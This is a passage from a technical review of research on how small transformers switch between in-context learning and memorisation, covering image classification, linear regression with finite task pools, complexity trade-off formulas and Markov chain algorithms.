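Bryan Chan and colleagues, whose formula mixes a memory predictor with a context predictor, offered a more general explanation. Early in training, the model has seen few examples of each class, so the context predictor is better. As the model sees more examples of a class, the memory predictor may eventually have the smaller error for that class, and the mixture then shifts towards memory. With 12,800 equally common classes, a model needs eight times as many sequences as with 1,600 to see each class the same number of times, which fits the slower decline that Singh and colleagues found.

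This account predicts that in-context learning fades only if memory ends up working better. Bryan Chan and colleagues give examples in which in-context learning persists. They acknowledge that their theory leaves open the case in Singh and colleagues' experiments, where both methods could in principle do equally well. Chan and colleagues' Gemini Nano 1 experiment is weak evidence about what longer pretraining on ordinary text would do, because they chose fine-tuning data that encouraged memorisation.

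The order can also reverse. Ku, Griffiths and Chan, in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*, compared the Omniglot task with one in which the model predicts values of a sine wave. The model relied on context first and memory later on Omniglot, but did the opposite on the sine waves. Ku and colleagues argue that a transformer first adopts whichever method is easier to learn, even if the other is better in the long run. They estimated how hard each method was to learn by its prequential codelength, the sum of the prediction errors a model makes while it learns. When they greatly reduced the vocabulary in the Omniglot task, memory became easier to learn and appeared first.

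### A third algorithm

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the decline of in-context learning in a network with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no feed-forward layers. Each sequence had two labelled drawings and a query, and one of the two drawings always showed the query's character. Accuracy on the in-weights test barely rose above chance, so ordinary memory had not replaced in-context learning in the long run.

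Singh and colleagues found that the network had moved to a hybrid method, which they call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). It gives the label that the query's character had in training, but only if that label appears somewhere in the context. They used four tests to tell the methods apart. Suppose that in training X has the label 24, Y has 25 and Z has 26, and that the query is always X:

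| Test | Context | In-context learning | CIWL | Pure memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | no match | 24 |
| In-weights | Y 25, Z 26 | no match | no match | 24 |
| CIWL | Y 24, Z 26 | no match | 24 | 24 |
| Flip | X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

The flip test shows which method dominates when both are present. Early in training the network mostly gave 25 in cases like the one above, and by the end it almost always gave 24. The change was gradual, and both methods were active from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

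In the trained network, heads in the second layer attend from the query to the label that the query's character had in training, whichever drawing that label follows in the current sequence, and copy it to the output. To check that these heads do the copying, Singh and colleagues forced each one to attend more to the right or the wrong label, and the output changed accordingly. The associations between a drawing and an earlier label are skip-trigrams, and eight heads have to store about 12,800 of them, probably in overlapping form.

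### How the two methods share a circuit

The trained network depended on its first layer for CIWL, even though a single attention layer can learn CIWL. CIWL accuracy was 98.7%, with chance at 50%. It fell to 57.5% when the researchers removed the first layer's influence on where the second layer attends, and to 59.3% when they removed its influence on what the second layer copies.

This is because CIWL reuses the second layer of the induction circuit. During the in-context phase, first-layer heads act as previous-token heads, which copy the identity of each drawing to the position of the label after it. Later, the first-layer heads at each label attend to the label itself, and the second layer matches the query to the label instead of the preceding drawing. Singh and colleagues think the first layer learns to turn each label into something like a typical drawing of its character, though they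 could not confirm this directly.

Combining weights from different stages of training showed where in the network the change happened. After the initial jump in performance, earlier versions of the network kept almost all of their behaviour, including the in-context phase, when their second layer was replaced with the final one. Freezing the first layer at any point stopped the behaviour from changing further. So the second layer stays largely the same while the first switches from one method to the other.

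The shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. When labels changed in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network went a long time without improving. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from the end of a normal run. Because that layer had already taken part in in-context learning, they repeated the test with second layers from a network trained on data on which only CIWL could work. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million sequences still made in-context learning possible, but earlier and later ones did not. In-context learning can therefore be easier to acquire when the data also support another method.

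The two methods also compete. When Singh and colleagues continued training early versions of the CIWL-only network on normal bursty data, in-context learning appeared for a while and then faded. When they started from later versions, in which CIWL was fully formed, it never appeared. The term "coopetition" describes this mix of cooperation and competition. In-context learning can emerge because CIWL supplies part of its circuit but develops more slowly.

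### Removing the long-run preference

Singh and colleagues captured this in a small mathematical model. Simplifying their notation, the loss is

L = (E₁ + μ) · E₂ + λ‖a‖²‖d‖²

E₁, the error of in-context learning, depends on the learned vectors a, b and c. E₂, the error of CIWL, depends on d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c stand for the second layer, while a and d stand for the two uses of the first layer. The last term penalises using the first layer in both ways at once. The researchers made d longer than a, so CIWL is slower to learn.

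If μ = 0, perfecting either method can bring the loss to zero, and the one learned faster stays. If μ is positive, perfect in-context learning still leaves a loss of μE₂, so training continues to improve d, and the penalty drives a back to zero. Simulations with a positive μ reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning. They also showed CIWL briefly getting worse, which the researchers then found in the transformer's loss too. The researchers put the preference for CIWL in by hand, so the model shows how in-context learning can disappear but does not explain why CIWL is better in the long run.

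It does suggest that removing whatever disadvantage μ represents would prevent the disappearance. CIWL matches the query to a label that never changes, while in-context learning has to match it to another drawing of the same character. Singh and colleagues therefore made the relevant drawing in the context identical to the query. Each character still had 20 drawings across the data, so memorising it was no easier. In-context learning then persisted in the small network. In a 12-layer network trained on longer sequences, it showed no sign of declining, although it had not fully disappeared in the comparison run without identical drawings either.

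This result refines the earlier finding about variation within a class. Variation between sequences makes characters harder to memorise, and exact matches within a sequence make the context easier to use. Text may be closer to this favourable combination than the drawings are, because every occurrence of a token starts with the same embedding. The earlier LLaMA experiment used clusters of five different tokens as classes, so matches were often inexact, and the warning about language models based on it may be too strong.

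### When the model has to infer the task

A model can copy an answer only if the answer is in the context. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on sequences where the answer is usually missing. Each of three tasks assigns its own labels to the same 64 items. Each input contains four labelled items from one task, followed by a query item that may not be among the four. The model has to infer the task from the examples and recall the query's label in that task.

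Accuracy rose in three stages, each with its own circuit:

1. At 30–40% accuracy, both layers attend only to the query. The network remembers the item's possible labels and guesses between them.
2. At about 75%, the first layer also attends to the labels in the context, but not to which item each label belongs to.
3. At 100%, the first layer joins each item to its label, and the second layer uses the joined pairs to identify the task.

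The middle stage works by elimination. Minegishi and colleagues analysed a simpler case with two tasks, in which every item has its own label and every item's label changes between tasks. The query then has two possible labels. If one of them appears in the context, it belongs to a different item in the current task, so the other must be right. With K items and four examples, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1). Otherwise the model has to guess between the two. The expected accuracy is therefore 1/2 + 2/(K − 1), or 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. The accuracy of networks restricted to this circuit closely matched these predictions.

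Like CIWL, the circuit combines remembered labels with the labels in the context. It uses them to rule out an answer instead of selecting one. Training replaces the circuit because elimination often fails. Accuracy during this stage also rose when Minegishi and colleagues shuffled the labels among the examples, because the circuit ignores which item each label follows. They propose that similar circuits explain why large language models still benefit from examples with random labels, but they did not test this by intervening on a language model.

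The data determined which stages appeared. With 128 or more items, the network skipped the middle stage, because elimination rarely helps with so many. Greater variation within each class also made it skip stages that depend on memorised labels. When one task was much more common than the others, the network memorised that task first and went straight to the final circuit for the rest.

With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly even though attention patterns still changed abruptly. One head relied on memory while the other developed the full circuit. The algorithm can therefore change suddenly without a jump in accuracy. In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, Minegishi and colleagues found that on a sentiment task, attention from labels to their examples was stronger in early layers, and attention from the query to the labels was stronger in later ones. This order fits the final circuit,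 but attention patterns alone don't show that GPT2-XL uses it.

### People and transformers on the same task

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave versions of the task to 530 people across several experiments. Participants saw an image surrounded by a ring of seven images and seven digits. During training, the ring always contained a copy of the central image, and the correct digit was three steps clockwise from that copy. Nobody told the participants this rule. They could discover it from feedback or memorise the digit for each image.

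In the first experiment, four groups of 30 people trained with different amounts of skew. All the groups did similarly well by the end of training but had learned different things. People trained with no skew scored 86% on new images and 7% when they had to rely on memory, while those trained with a skew of α = 4 scored 17% and 97%. Small transformers showed the same reversal at about α = 1.

Results at the extremes of skew are weak evidence of a preference for context or memory, because the data there favoured one method so heavily. With no skew, each training image appeared as the query only once, so memory was no help. At α = 4, one image was the query in 139 of 150 trials. The memory test used the same skew, so someone who remembered a single digit could score over 90%.

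The results at α = 1 cast doubt on the earlier claim that a Zipfian distribution gives one model both abilities. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found that some transformers learned from context and others from memory, so only the average suggested a balance. They found the same in networks with up to ten layers. But in their training data the answer was always available from the context, whereas a tenth of Stephanie Chan and colleagues' sequences were non-bursty and rewarded memory directly. In their 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues had also found both abilities in the same network at α = 1, using only bursty sequences and stopping before in-context learning faded. The newer results show that a Zipfian distribution isn't always enough to produce both abilities in one model, but leave open whether averaging produced the original finding.

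A composite distribution worked better, with half the queries drawn from a uniform distribution and half from a skewed one with α = 2. Some images recurred often enough to memorise, while many others were new or rare. With this mix, about 62% of the transformers and 34% of the people did well on both tests.

The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied half first were better at applying the rule to new images than people who saw the repetitive half first, and just as good at remembering old ones. Transformers learned whichever method suited the first half and then lost it during the second.

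In a further experiment, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield blurred the screen and let participants uncover small areas with the mouse. People who had trained without skew uncovered the matching image in about 85% of trials, compared with 43% for those who had trained with α = 2. They then usually uncovered the digit three steps away. This search and lookup resemble the operations of an induction head, but the transformer performs them in the opposite order. Its first layer links every image to its digit and its second layer searches for the match, whereas people searched first and looked up only the digit they needed.

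## Regression with a limited pool of tasks

Minegishi and colleagues' network had only three tasks to remember. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on pools of up to about a million tasks. They wanted to know when a model stops relying on stored tasks and uses a method that also works on new ones. Their tasks were linear regression problems, for which the best predictions have exact formulas, so they could compare a transformer's outputs with those of two known algorithms.

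### The training data

In the main experiments, a task is a list of eight weights, w. An input x is a list of eight random numbers, and its answer is

y = w · x + noise

where w · x means multiplying each weight by the matching input number and adding up the results. A sequence contains 16 inputs and their answers, all from the same task. The model predicts each answer from the pairs before it, so it has no examples for the first prediction and 15 for the last. Training reduces the average squared error.

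Before training, the researchers drew a pool of weight lists from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each training sequence used one list picked at random from the pool, with new inputs and new noise. The model therefore trained on the same tasks many times but never on the same sequence twice. Task diversity is the number of lists in the pool. The researchers tested the model on tasks from the pool and on new tasks drawn from the same normal distribution.

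### Two reference predictors

Both reference predictors use Bayes' rule and differ only in their prior, which gives the probability of each task before any examples. They update the prior as examples arrive, use the result to compute an estimate ŵ of the weights, and predict the next answer as ŵ · x.

The memorising predictor assumes that the task comes from the pool and that every task in the pool is equally likely. It gives task i the probability pᵢ and averages the stored weights:

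pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) ÷ Σₖ exp(−Eₖ / 2σ²)

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples so far, and σ² is the noise variance. Tasks that fit the examples badly soon lose nearly all their probability.

The generalising predictor assumes that the weights come from the normal distribution, so any weights are possible. The result is a standard statistical method called ridge regression:

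ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs so far, y contains their answers, and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I shrinks the estimate towards zero, which matters most when there are few examples. The formula doesn't depend on the pool, so it works as well on new tasks as on those in the pool.

### An example with one weight

Suppose each task has a single weight, the pool contains only +1 and −1, and the noise variance is 1. The model has seen one example, with x = 1 and y = 0.5. The weight +1 is off by 0.5 and the weight −1 is off by 1.5, so the squared errors are 0.25 and 2.25. Exponentiating minus half of each squared error gives about 0.88 and 0.32, which normalise to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The memorising estimate is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. The ridge estimate is 0.5 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.25.

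More examples can move the two estimates further apart. After ten examples with x = 1 and an average answer of 0.5, the memorising estimate is above 0.999, while the ridge estimate is 5/11, or about 0.45. If the true weight is 0.5, which is not in the pool, the memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to a wrong weight.

Which predictor is better depends on where the test tasks come from. After one example at x = 1, the average squared errors of the two estimates are:

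| Source of the true weight | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| The pool (+1 or −1) | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| The standard normal distribution | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Training measures only the errors in the top row, so it favours memorising, though only weakly in this example.

### The diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues' main model had eight layers and trained for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step. With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, its errors closely matched those of the memorising predictor, and it did badly on new tasks. With larger pools, its errors moved towards those of ridge regression. The memorising predictor also approaches ridge regression as the pool grows, because a larger pool covers the normal distribution more densely, but the transformer needed far fewer tasks to do so.

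The researchers then kept each pool fixed and increased the number of training sequences. Seeing each task more often should make it easier to memorise, and for pools of about 1,000 to 16,000 tasks the model moved away from ridge regression and towards the memorising predictor. The effect reversed at a task diversity threshold between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks. Above this threshold, extra sequences brought the model closer to ridge regression, on both the pool's own tasks and new ones. The threshold was the same whether the researchers added sequences through larger batches or more training steps.

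Even just above the threshold, a model trains on many sequences from each task. The original training run contained 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 for each of 32,768 tasks. Raventós and colleagues also trained a smaller, four-layer model for up to 2 million steps. Its threshold was lower, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and did not change with longer training. Below the threshold, the small model first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, much as in-context learning faded in Singh and colleagues' image experiments. The time at which it turned away was roughly proportional to the pool size raised to the power 0.47, so it about doubled with four times as many tasks. For pools above 2¹⁰ tasks, the model did not turn away at the time expected from this trend, and it kept approaching ridge regression until training ended.

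Several other settings moved the threshold:

- It roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of weights per task, from about 2¹⁴ at 8 weights to 2¹⁶ at 32. The pool needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows much faster than that, so the transformer was not succeeding on new tasks simply because they resembled stored ones.
- Weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.
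- Adding layers to the small model or widening it raised the threshold. Widening the main model had no effect.

### Departing from the best answer for the pool

For a finite pool of any size, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible average training loss, because its prior is exactly the distribution that supplies the training tasks. A model that behaves like ridge regression is therefore less accurate on its training data than the memorising predictor. Raventós and colleagues call in-context learning above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it matches the Bayesian predictor for the normal distribution from which they drew the pool, rather than the one for the pool itself.

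This case is more puzzling than Kawata and colleagues' copying task, where both rules fit the training data perfectly, because here the model uses the algorithm that fits less well.

A model that can't store 32,768 tasks precisely might store blurred versions, which would cover the space between the originals. Raventós and colleagues tested whether this could explain the transformer's performance on new tasks. They modified the memorising predictor so that its prior spread each stored task into a small cloud, and chose the cloud size that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better, so imprecise storage of this simple kind doesn't account for its performance.

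They also tested tasks partway between two members of the pool. With 32 tasks in the pool, the transformer did as badly at the midpoint as the memorising predictor. With 1,024 tasks, it did better than the memorising predictor but worse than ridge regression. With 32,768, it matched ridge regression.

The models' weights provide further evidence. The researchers trained small models on finite pools of tasks and compared them with models that received a new task in every sequence. For pools of about 2¹³ tasks or more, averaging the weights of the two kinds of model produced a network whose training loss was nearly as low as theirs. Averaging networks that have reached unrelated solutions usually produces one that performs badly, so the models trained on large pools had probably found much the same solution as those with unlimited tasks.

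### A version with an exact solution

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, simplified the transformer until they could calculate its errors exactly. They used a single attention layer without softmax or feed-forward layers. Apart from a small extra term, its prediction for a new input x is

ŷ = x · Γ · (1/ℓ) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ

where ℓ is the number of examples in the context and Γ is a learned matrix. Multiplying each input by its answer and averaging the results gives a noisy, rescaled version of the task's weights. Γ corrects the scale and can reduce the noise. Because the output depends linearly on Γ, the best matrix for a set of training sequences has a direct formula, and there is no need to follow training step by step.

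Lu and colleagues then derived formulas for the error on the pool's tasks and on new ones, in the limit where the number of weights per task, d, grows towards infinity. The context length and the number of tasks grow in proportion to d, while the number of training sequences grows in proportion to d², as does the number of entries in Γ. The formulas show a phase transition as task diversity increases. With few tasks, the layer tends to memorise the pool, and with many it learns a method that works on new tasks.

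As the number of training sequences increases, the error on new tasks can fall, rise to a peak and fall again, a pattern known as double descent. This pattern appears in the theory because the layer is assumed to fit its training data as closely as possible.

The relevant quantity in this theory is the number of tasks divided by d. This fits Raventós and colleagues' finding that the threshold was roughly proportional to the number of weights. Lu and colleagues also found consistent scaling in experiments with full transformers. "Memorising" means something weaker here than it does for the reference predictor. A linear layer can adapt Γ to the pool as a whole, for instance by ignoring directions that none of the stored weight lists use, but it can't compute the exponentials that single out one stored task. The theory also describes the best matrix for the data, so it can't explain why a transformer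 would settle on a solution with a higher training loss than another available one.

### Ridge-like solutions that fade

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at models that approach ridge regression and then move away from it. They trained two-layer transformers on pools ranging from one task to 32,768, and on unlimited tasks. Each larger pool contained all the tasks in the smaller ones, so all the models had at least one task in common.

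| Tasks in the pool | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| Fewest | Went straight to the memorising predictor |
| 16 to 128 | Approached ridge regression, then moved to the memorising predictor |
| 182 and 256 | Approached ridge regression, then moved part of the way |
| 362 or more | Approached ridge regression and stayed there |

The threshold is far lower than the one for Raventós and colleagues' main model, although both studies used eight weights and 16 examples. The two groups used different networks and noise levels. Carroll and colleagues located the threshold by where each model ended up, while Raventós and colleagues located it by which way extra data moved the model. The number of tasks at the threshold is therefore not the same for every regression setup.

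Carroll and colleagues also traced each model's path through training without deciding in advance what to look for. They recorded every model's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the predictions varied. The second direction corresponded to the difference between the memorising and generalising predictors, although the analysis had used neither. Models trained on few tasks headed directly for the memorising predictor, while the paths of models trained on larger pools bent further towards ridge regression on the way. The two leading directions covered only 27.5% of the variation, so a plot of these paths leaves out much of what changed.

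To explain the detour, Carroll and colleagues borrowed a result from Bayesian statistics. With n training samples, a Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

where λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's complexity. Since log n grows much more slowly than n, complexity matters most when there is little data. Suppose the memorising solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 20. The learner then favours the ridge solution until n reaches about 19,800. A larger pool narrows the difference in loss, because the two predictors become more alike. If it falls to 0.005, the switch comes at about 42,600, and any increase in the complexity of the memorising solution delays it further.

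Measurements on the trained models partly supported this account. The loss advantage of memorising shrank as the pool grew. The estimated complexity of the memorising models rose with the pool size and overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where the detours began. But this complexity stopped rising above 32 tasks, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that these models may have only partly approximated the memorising predictor.

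The formula also implies that models should eventually move away from ridge regression for every finite pool, since n always outgrows log n. Yet the models trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training and a declining ability to learn as possible reasons. Another possibility is that gradient-based training, which isn't Bayesian inference, follows a different rule. Their experiments did not determine which explanation is correct.

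### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar trade-off into a formula for the transformer's actual outputs. They treat a partly trained model as a mixture:

output = p × memorising prediction + (1 − p) × generalising prediction

Bryan Chan and colleagues' model of the image task was also a mixture of two predictors, but its weights could differ for every input. Here p is the same for all inputs and depends only on the number of training steps N and the task diversity D:

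p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − log 2 × [K_M(D)^β − K_G(D)^β]

When η is zero, the two predictors have equal weight. When it is large and positive, the model memorises.

The left-hand term of η is the evidence from training. ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. A perfect Bayesian learner would, on average, gain the same amount of evidence from every sequence. Neural networks improve more slowly as training goes on, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace N with γN^(1−α).

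The other term is a penalty for complexity. K_M and K_G are the lengths of the shortest programs that implement the two predictors. No one can calculate these lengths exactly, so the researchers wrote each predictor as Python code, added any data it needed, compressed the result with four standard programs, and used the smallest file size as the estimate. The memorising predictor for regression has to include the whole pool, so its file grows with D, while the ridge regression file does not.

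That leaves three free parameters, which the researchers fitted to each transformer setup:

- α determines how quickly the returns from further training diminish.
- β determines how strongly complexity counts against a predictor.
- γ determines how much weight the difference in loss carries.

Early in training there is little evidence, so the simpler predictor dominates. In the regression task with a large pool, that is ridge regression. Evidence for the memorising predictor then accumulates until it outweighs the penalty, and the model changes over. Setting η to zero gives the time of the crossover:

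N* = [complexity penalty / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, the exponent would be 2, so a larger pool that doubled the penalty and halved ΔL would delay the crossover by a factor of 16. On this account, the diversity threshold is the pool size at which the crossover comes after training ends.

Wurgaft and colleagues therefore reject the "non-Bayesian" label. In their view, a learner that initially prefers simple predictors can be acting optimally when it uses ridge regression, even though another predictor has a lower training loss.

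### How well the formula fits

The researchers tested the formula on regression, an urn problem and a classification problem, with pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks. In the urn problem, each sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the model predicts the type of the next ball. The classification problem is a simplified version of the labelled image sequences, with lists of random numbers in place of drawings. Each labelled item in it counts as a task.

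| Setting | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor | Match with transformer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | Average the stored urns, weighted by how well they fit the draws | Count each type of ball, add one to each count, and convert to proportions | Rank correlation 0.97 |
| Regression | Average the stored weights, as above | Ridge regression | R² 0.97 |
| Classification | Recall the stored label of the query item | Copy the label of a similar item in the context | Agreement 0.92 |

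These are averages over 72 combinations of setting, context length, task size and network width, each with 11 training runs. For each combination, the researchers fitted the parameters to 80% of the pairs of training time and pool size and held out the rest. The fit was good on both parts. They also measured directly where each transformer lay between the two predictors. The formula's values of p correlated with these measured positions at 0.98 or higher in every setting, although the measurements had not been used in the fitting.

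The formula also predicted the shape of the change, which the researchers checked mainly on urns. For a fixed pool, the move towards memorising followed the predicted S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α). Behaviour changed fastest where the two predictors had equal weight, as predicted. The formula further predicted that the crossover time would grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. To test this on large pools, Wurgaft and colleagues trained on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million. Growth was faster than proportional, but these two crossovers came even later than predicted.

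Widening the feed-forward layers made memorising more common and lowered the fitted value of β. A larger network may therefore have a smaller penalty for complexity. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that enlarging their small model raised the threshold.

The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues measured the distance to ridge regression and found that it kept shrinking. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance to both predictors in regression models trained on 256 and 512 tasks. Both distances shrank, but the one to the memorising predictor shrank faster. They conclude that these models were already shifting towards memorising and would probably finish doing so with enough training. However, they extrapolated from 100,000 steps, and the 2-million-step runs by Raventós and colleagues showed no such shift.

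### Whether training makes this trade-off

A formula can match a model's behaviour without describing how training produced it. Across much of the range that Wurgaft and colleagues tested, the model's behaviour is close to that of either the generalising or the memorising predictor, so a formula that correctly locates the boundary between them will get most outputs right. Any account in which generalising comes first and memorising overtakes it later will predict a similar boundary, including one based only on differences in how fast circuits learn, with no penalty for complexity. Singh and colleagues found that two strategies can share parts of a circuit and help each other form, which the formula omits because it scores each predictor separately.

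The measure of complexity, the size of a compressed Python file, is the least secure part because it may not reflect how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement. The fitted exponent β can compensate for some of the mismatch, but in three classification setups the mismatch was too large. When there were few items to remember, the transformers memorised them, even though the memorising and generalising predictors had similar losses and file sizes. Wurgaft and colleagues obtained a good fit in these setups only after multiplying the generalising predictor's file size by five.

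The curves also departed from the theory late in training. When the memorising predictor has the lower loss, p should eventually reach 1, but in models trained with a constant learning rate (the size of the training steps) it often levelled off earlier. Gradually reducing the learning rate sometimes removed this plateau. In regression, this worked when the learning rate was built up over the first 500 steps of training, but not when it was built up over the first 5,000. The theory can't account for this difference because it depends only on loss, complexity and training time.

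Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how training carries out the trade-off, or how a trained network weighs the two predictors. Their approach comes from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a task under certain limits and leaves the mechanism open. They defend it by noting that the formula predicted results for combinations of training time and pool size that were not used to fit it. The formula also works for the urn task, which a one-layer transformer learns without forming induction heads, so an explanation specific to induction heads could not cover all three settings.

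They also removed parts of the formula. Without α, the formula predicted the change to memorising much too early, and without β it penalised complexity far too severely. These tests show that this formula needs its parameters, but they don't show that a formula built on a different idea would fail. A more direct test would change the complexity of the memorising predictor while keeping its advantage in loss the same, for example by comparing a pool of unrelated weight lists with an equally varied pool that a short rule generates. If complexity drives the choice, and a transformer can exploit the rule, it should memorise the second pool sooner.

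## Markov chains: four algorithms and what separates them

In the regression studies, a transformer's behaviour lies between two algorithms. Sequences from Markov chains allow at least four, because models can differ both in which sequence statistics they use and in whether they rely on stored tasks. Researchers have traced the circuit behind each of the four and moved the boundary between two of them by changing how fast the model learns one of the circuits.

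A Markov chain produces a sequence of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A transition table lists those probabilities. Here are two chains with the states A and B:

| Current state | Sticky chain: next is A | Sticky chain: next is B | Switching chain: next is A | Switching chain: next is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

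Both chains spend half their time in each state in the long run, so counting As and Bs can't distinguish them. Counting pairs of neighbouring states can, because AB and BA are much more common in the switching chain.

### From single counts to pair counts

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on sequences that each came from a new random chain, usually with two or three states. The model had to work out the transition probabilities from the sequence itself. With k states, and every set of transition probabilities equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the probability that state j follows state i is

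(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

where cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i so far, and Nᵢ is the number of transitions out of i. If A has led to B four times out of four in a two-state chain, the estimate is 5/6.

The transformers reached this solution in stages. They first gave every state the same probability, but soon predicted each state in proportion to how often it had occurred in the sequence. After a long plateau, the loss dropped suddenly and the predictions came close to the pair-counting formula. This drop never occurred in transformers with only one layer.

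Edelman and colleagues call the final circuit a statistical induction head. It works like an ordinary induction head, but the current state has usually occurred many times before, so the second layer spreads its attention over all the positions right after those occurrences. Averaging the states at those positions gives the proportion of times each state followed the current one.

The single-count stage seems to slow learning. Transformers learned to count pairs much faster when trained on chains in which single counts carried no information, even when tested on the original kind of chain. In the image networks of Singh and colleagues, by contrast, a rival strategy supplied part of the circuit for in-context learning.

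A simplified model may explain why the stages come in this order. It has one set of weights for how far back the first layer attends and another for which states the second layer matches. The first gradient step correctly pushes the second layer towards matching each state with itself, but it pushes the first layer mainly towards attending to the current position, which doesn't help count pairs. While the second layer's matching is weak, this combination amounts to counting single states. Attending one position back becomes the strongest option only at the second step.

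The calculation also predicts that, as a side effect, the first layer will develop some preference for looking back three, five or any other odd number of places. Only looking back one place is useful, but Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop in loss. They also trained transformers on sequences in which the next state depends on the previous two. With three heads per layer, the models first guessed uniformly, then used counts of single states, then pairs, and finally triples.

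### A limited pool of chains

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this experiment assumes unlimited data. Every sequence comes from a new chain, so the model has no recurring chains to memorise. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) instead drew a fixed pool of 4 to 2,048 ten-state chains before training. Every training sequence was 512 states long and came from a chain in the pool, much as each regression sequence came from a stored list of weights.

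Four algorithms are then available. Suppose the pool contains only the sticky and switching chains, and the model has seen A B A B A B A B A:

| Algorithm | How it predicts the next state | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state generalising | Count how often each state has occurred | 0.45 |
| Pair generalising | Count which states have followed the current state | 0.83 |
| Single-state memorising | Use the state counts to identify the stored chain, then use its transition table | 0.40 |
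| Pair memorising | Use the pairs to identify the stored chain, then use its transition table | 0.60 |

The two generalising algorithms add one to each count before calculating the proportions. Single-state memorising can't distinguish the chains, because both spend equal time in A and B, so it averages their probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. Pair memorising gives 0.6, because it calculates that the sequence is about 6,600 times more likely under the switching chain. If the sequence came from a third chain that always alternates, only pair generalising would approach the right answer as the sequence grew longer.

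Park and colleagues used two tests to tell these algorithms apart in a trained model. First, they shuffled the input, which keeps the state counts but destroys the pairs, so it should change a model's predictions only if the model uses pairs. Second, to detect memorising, they gave the model a sequence from a new chain and checked whether the transition table implied by its predictions was closer to the pool than to an equally large set of unseen chains. Together, the tests divided the combinations of training time and pool size into four regions, one for each algorithm.

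### Fitting a model as a mixture

A model near the border of two regions may combine algorithms. Park and colleagues therefore described its output as

output ≈ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄

where p₁ to p₄ are the predictions of the four algorithms. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. The researchers chose the weights that minimised the squared difference from the model's actual output, using only sequences from chains in the pool. The fits were close to perfect.

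With 64 chains, the weight moved from single-state generalising to pair generalising, then began to shift slowly to pair memorising after about 1,000 training steps. The weights also predicted how well the model would do on new chains, including the later decline in its performance. In a model that encoded position differently and was trained on 128 chains, the fit showed changes of algorithm that were hard to see in the loss on the pool's chains, which fell smoothly.

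This method can only find algorithms on the researchers' list, and a good fit doesn't show that the model computes each of them separately. In the example above, a prediction of 0.60 could come from pair memorising alone, or from a mixture of roughly 38% pair generalising and 62% single-state generalising. Fitting many sequences at once usually rules out one of these explanations, but not when two algorithms make similar predictions on all of them.

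The regions also moved when Park and colleagues changed the model or the data:

- Making the model four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for pair generalising to appear by a factor of 16, to 1,024. The researchers think that wider models learn to memorise sooner.
- With two states instead of ten, pair generalising almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A table for two states has only two free numbers, compared with 90 for ten states, so each chain takes much less storage.
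- When each token recorded the latest transition as well as the current state, single-state memorising disappeared. The model could then count pairs without first building a head to look one place back.

### How close a model is to each algorithm

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) used the same task to find the circuits behind the four regions and the causes of the boundaries between them. Their main model has two layers, each with one attention head and a feed-forward network, and reads sequences of up to 256 states. They trained it on pools of 8 to 1,024 chains, again with ten states each.

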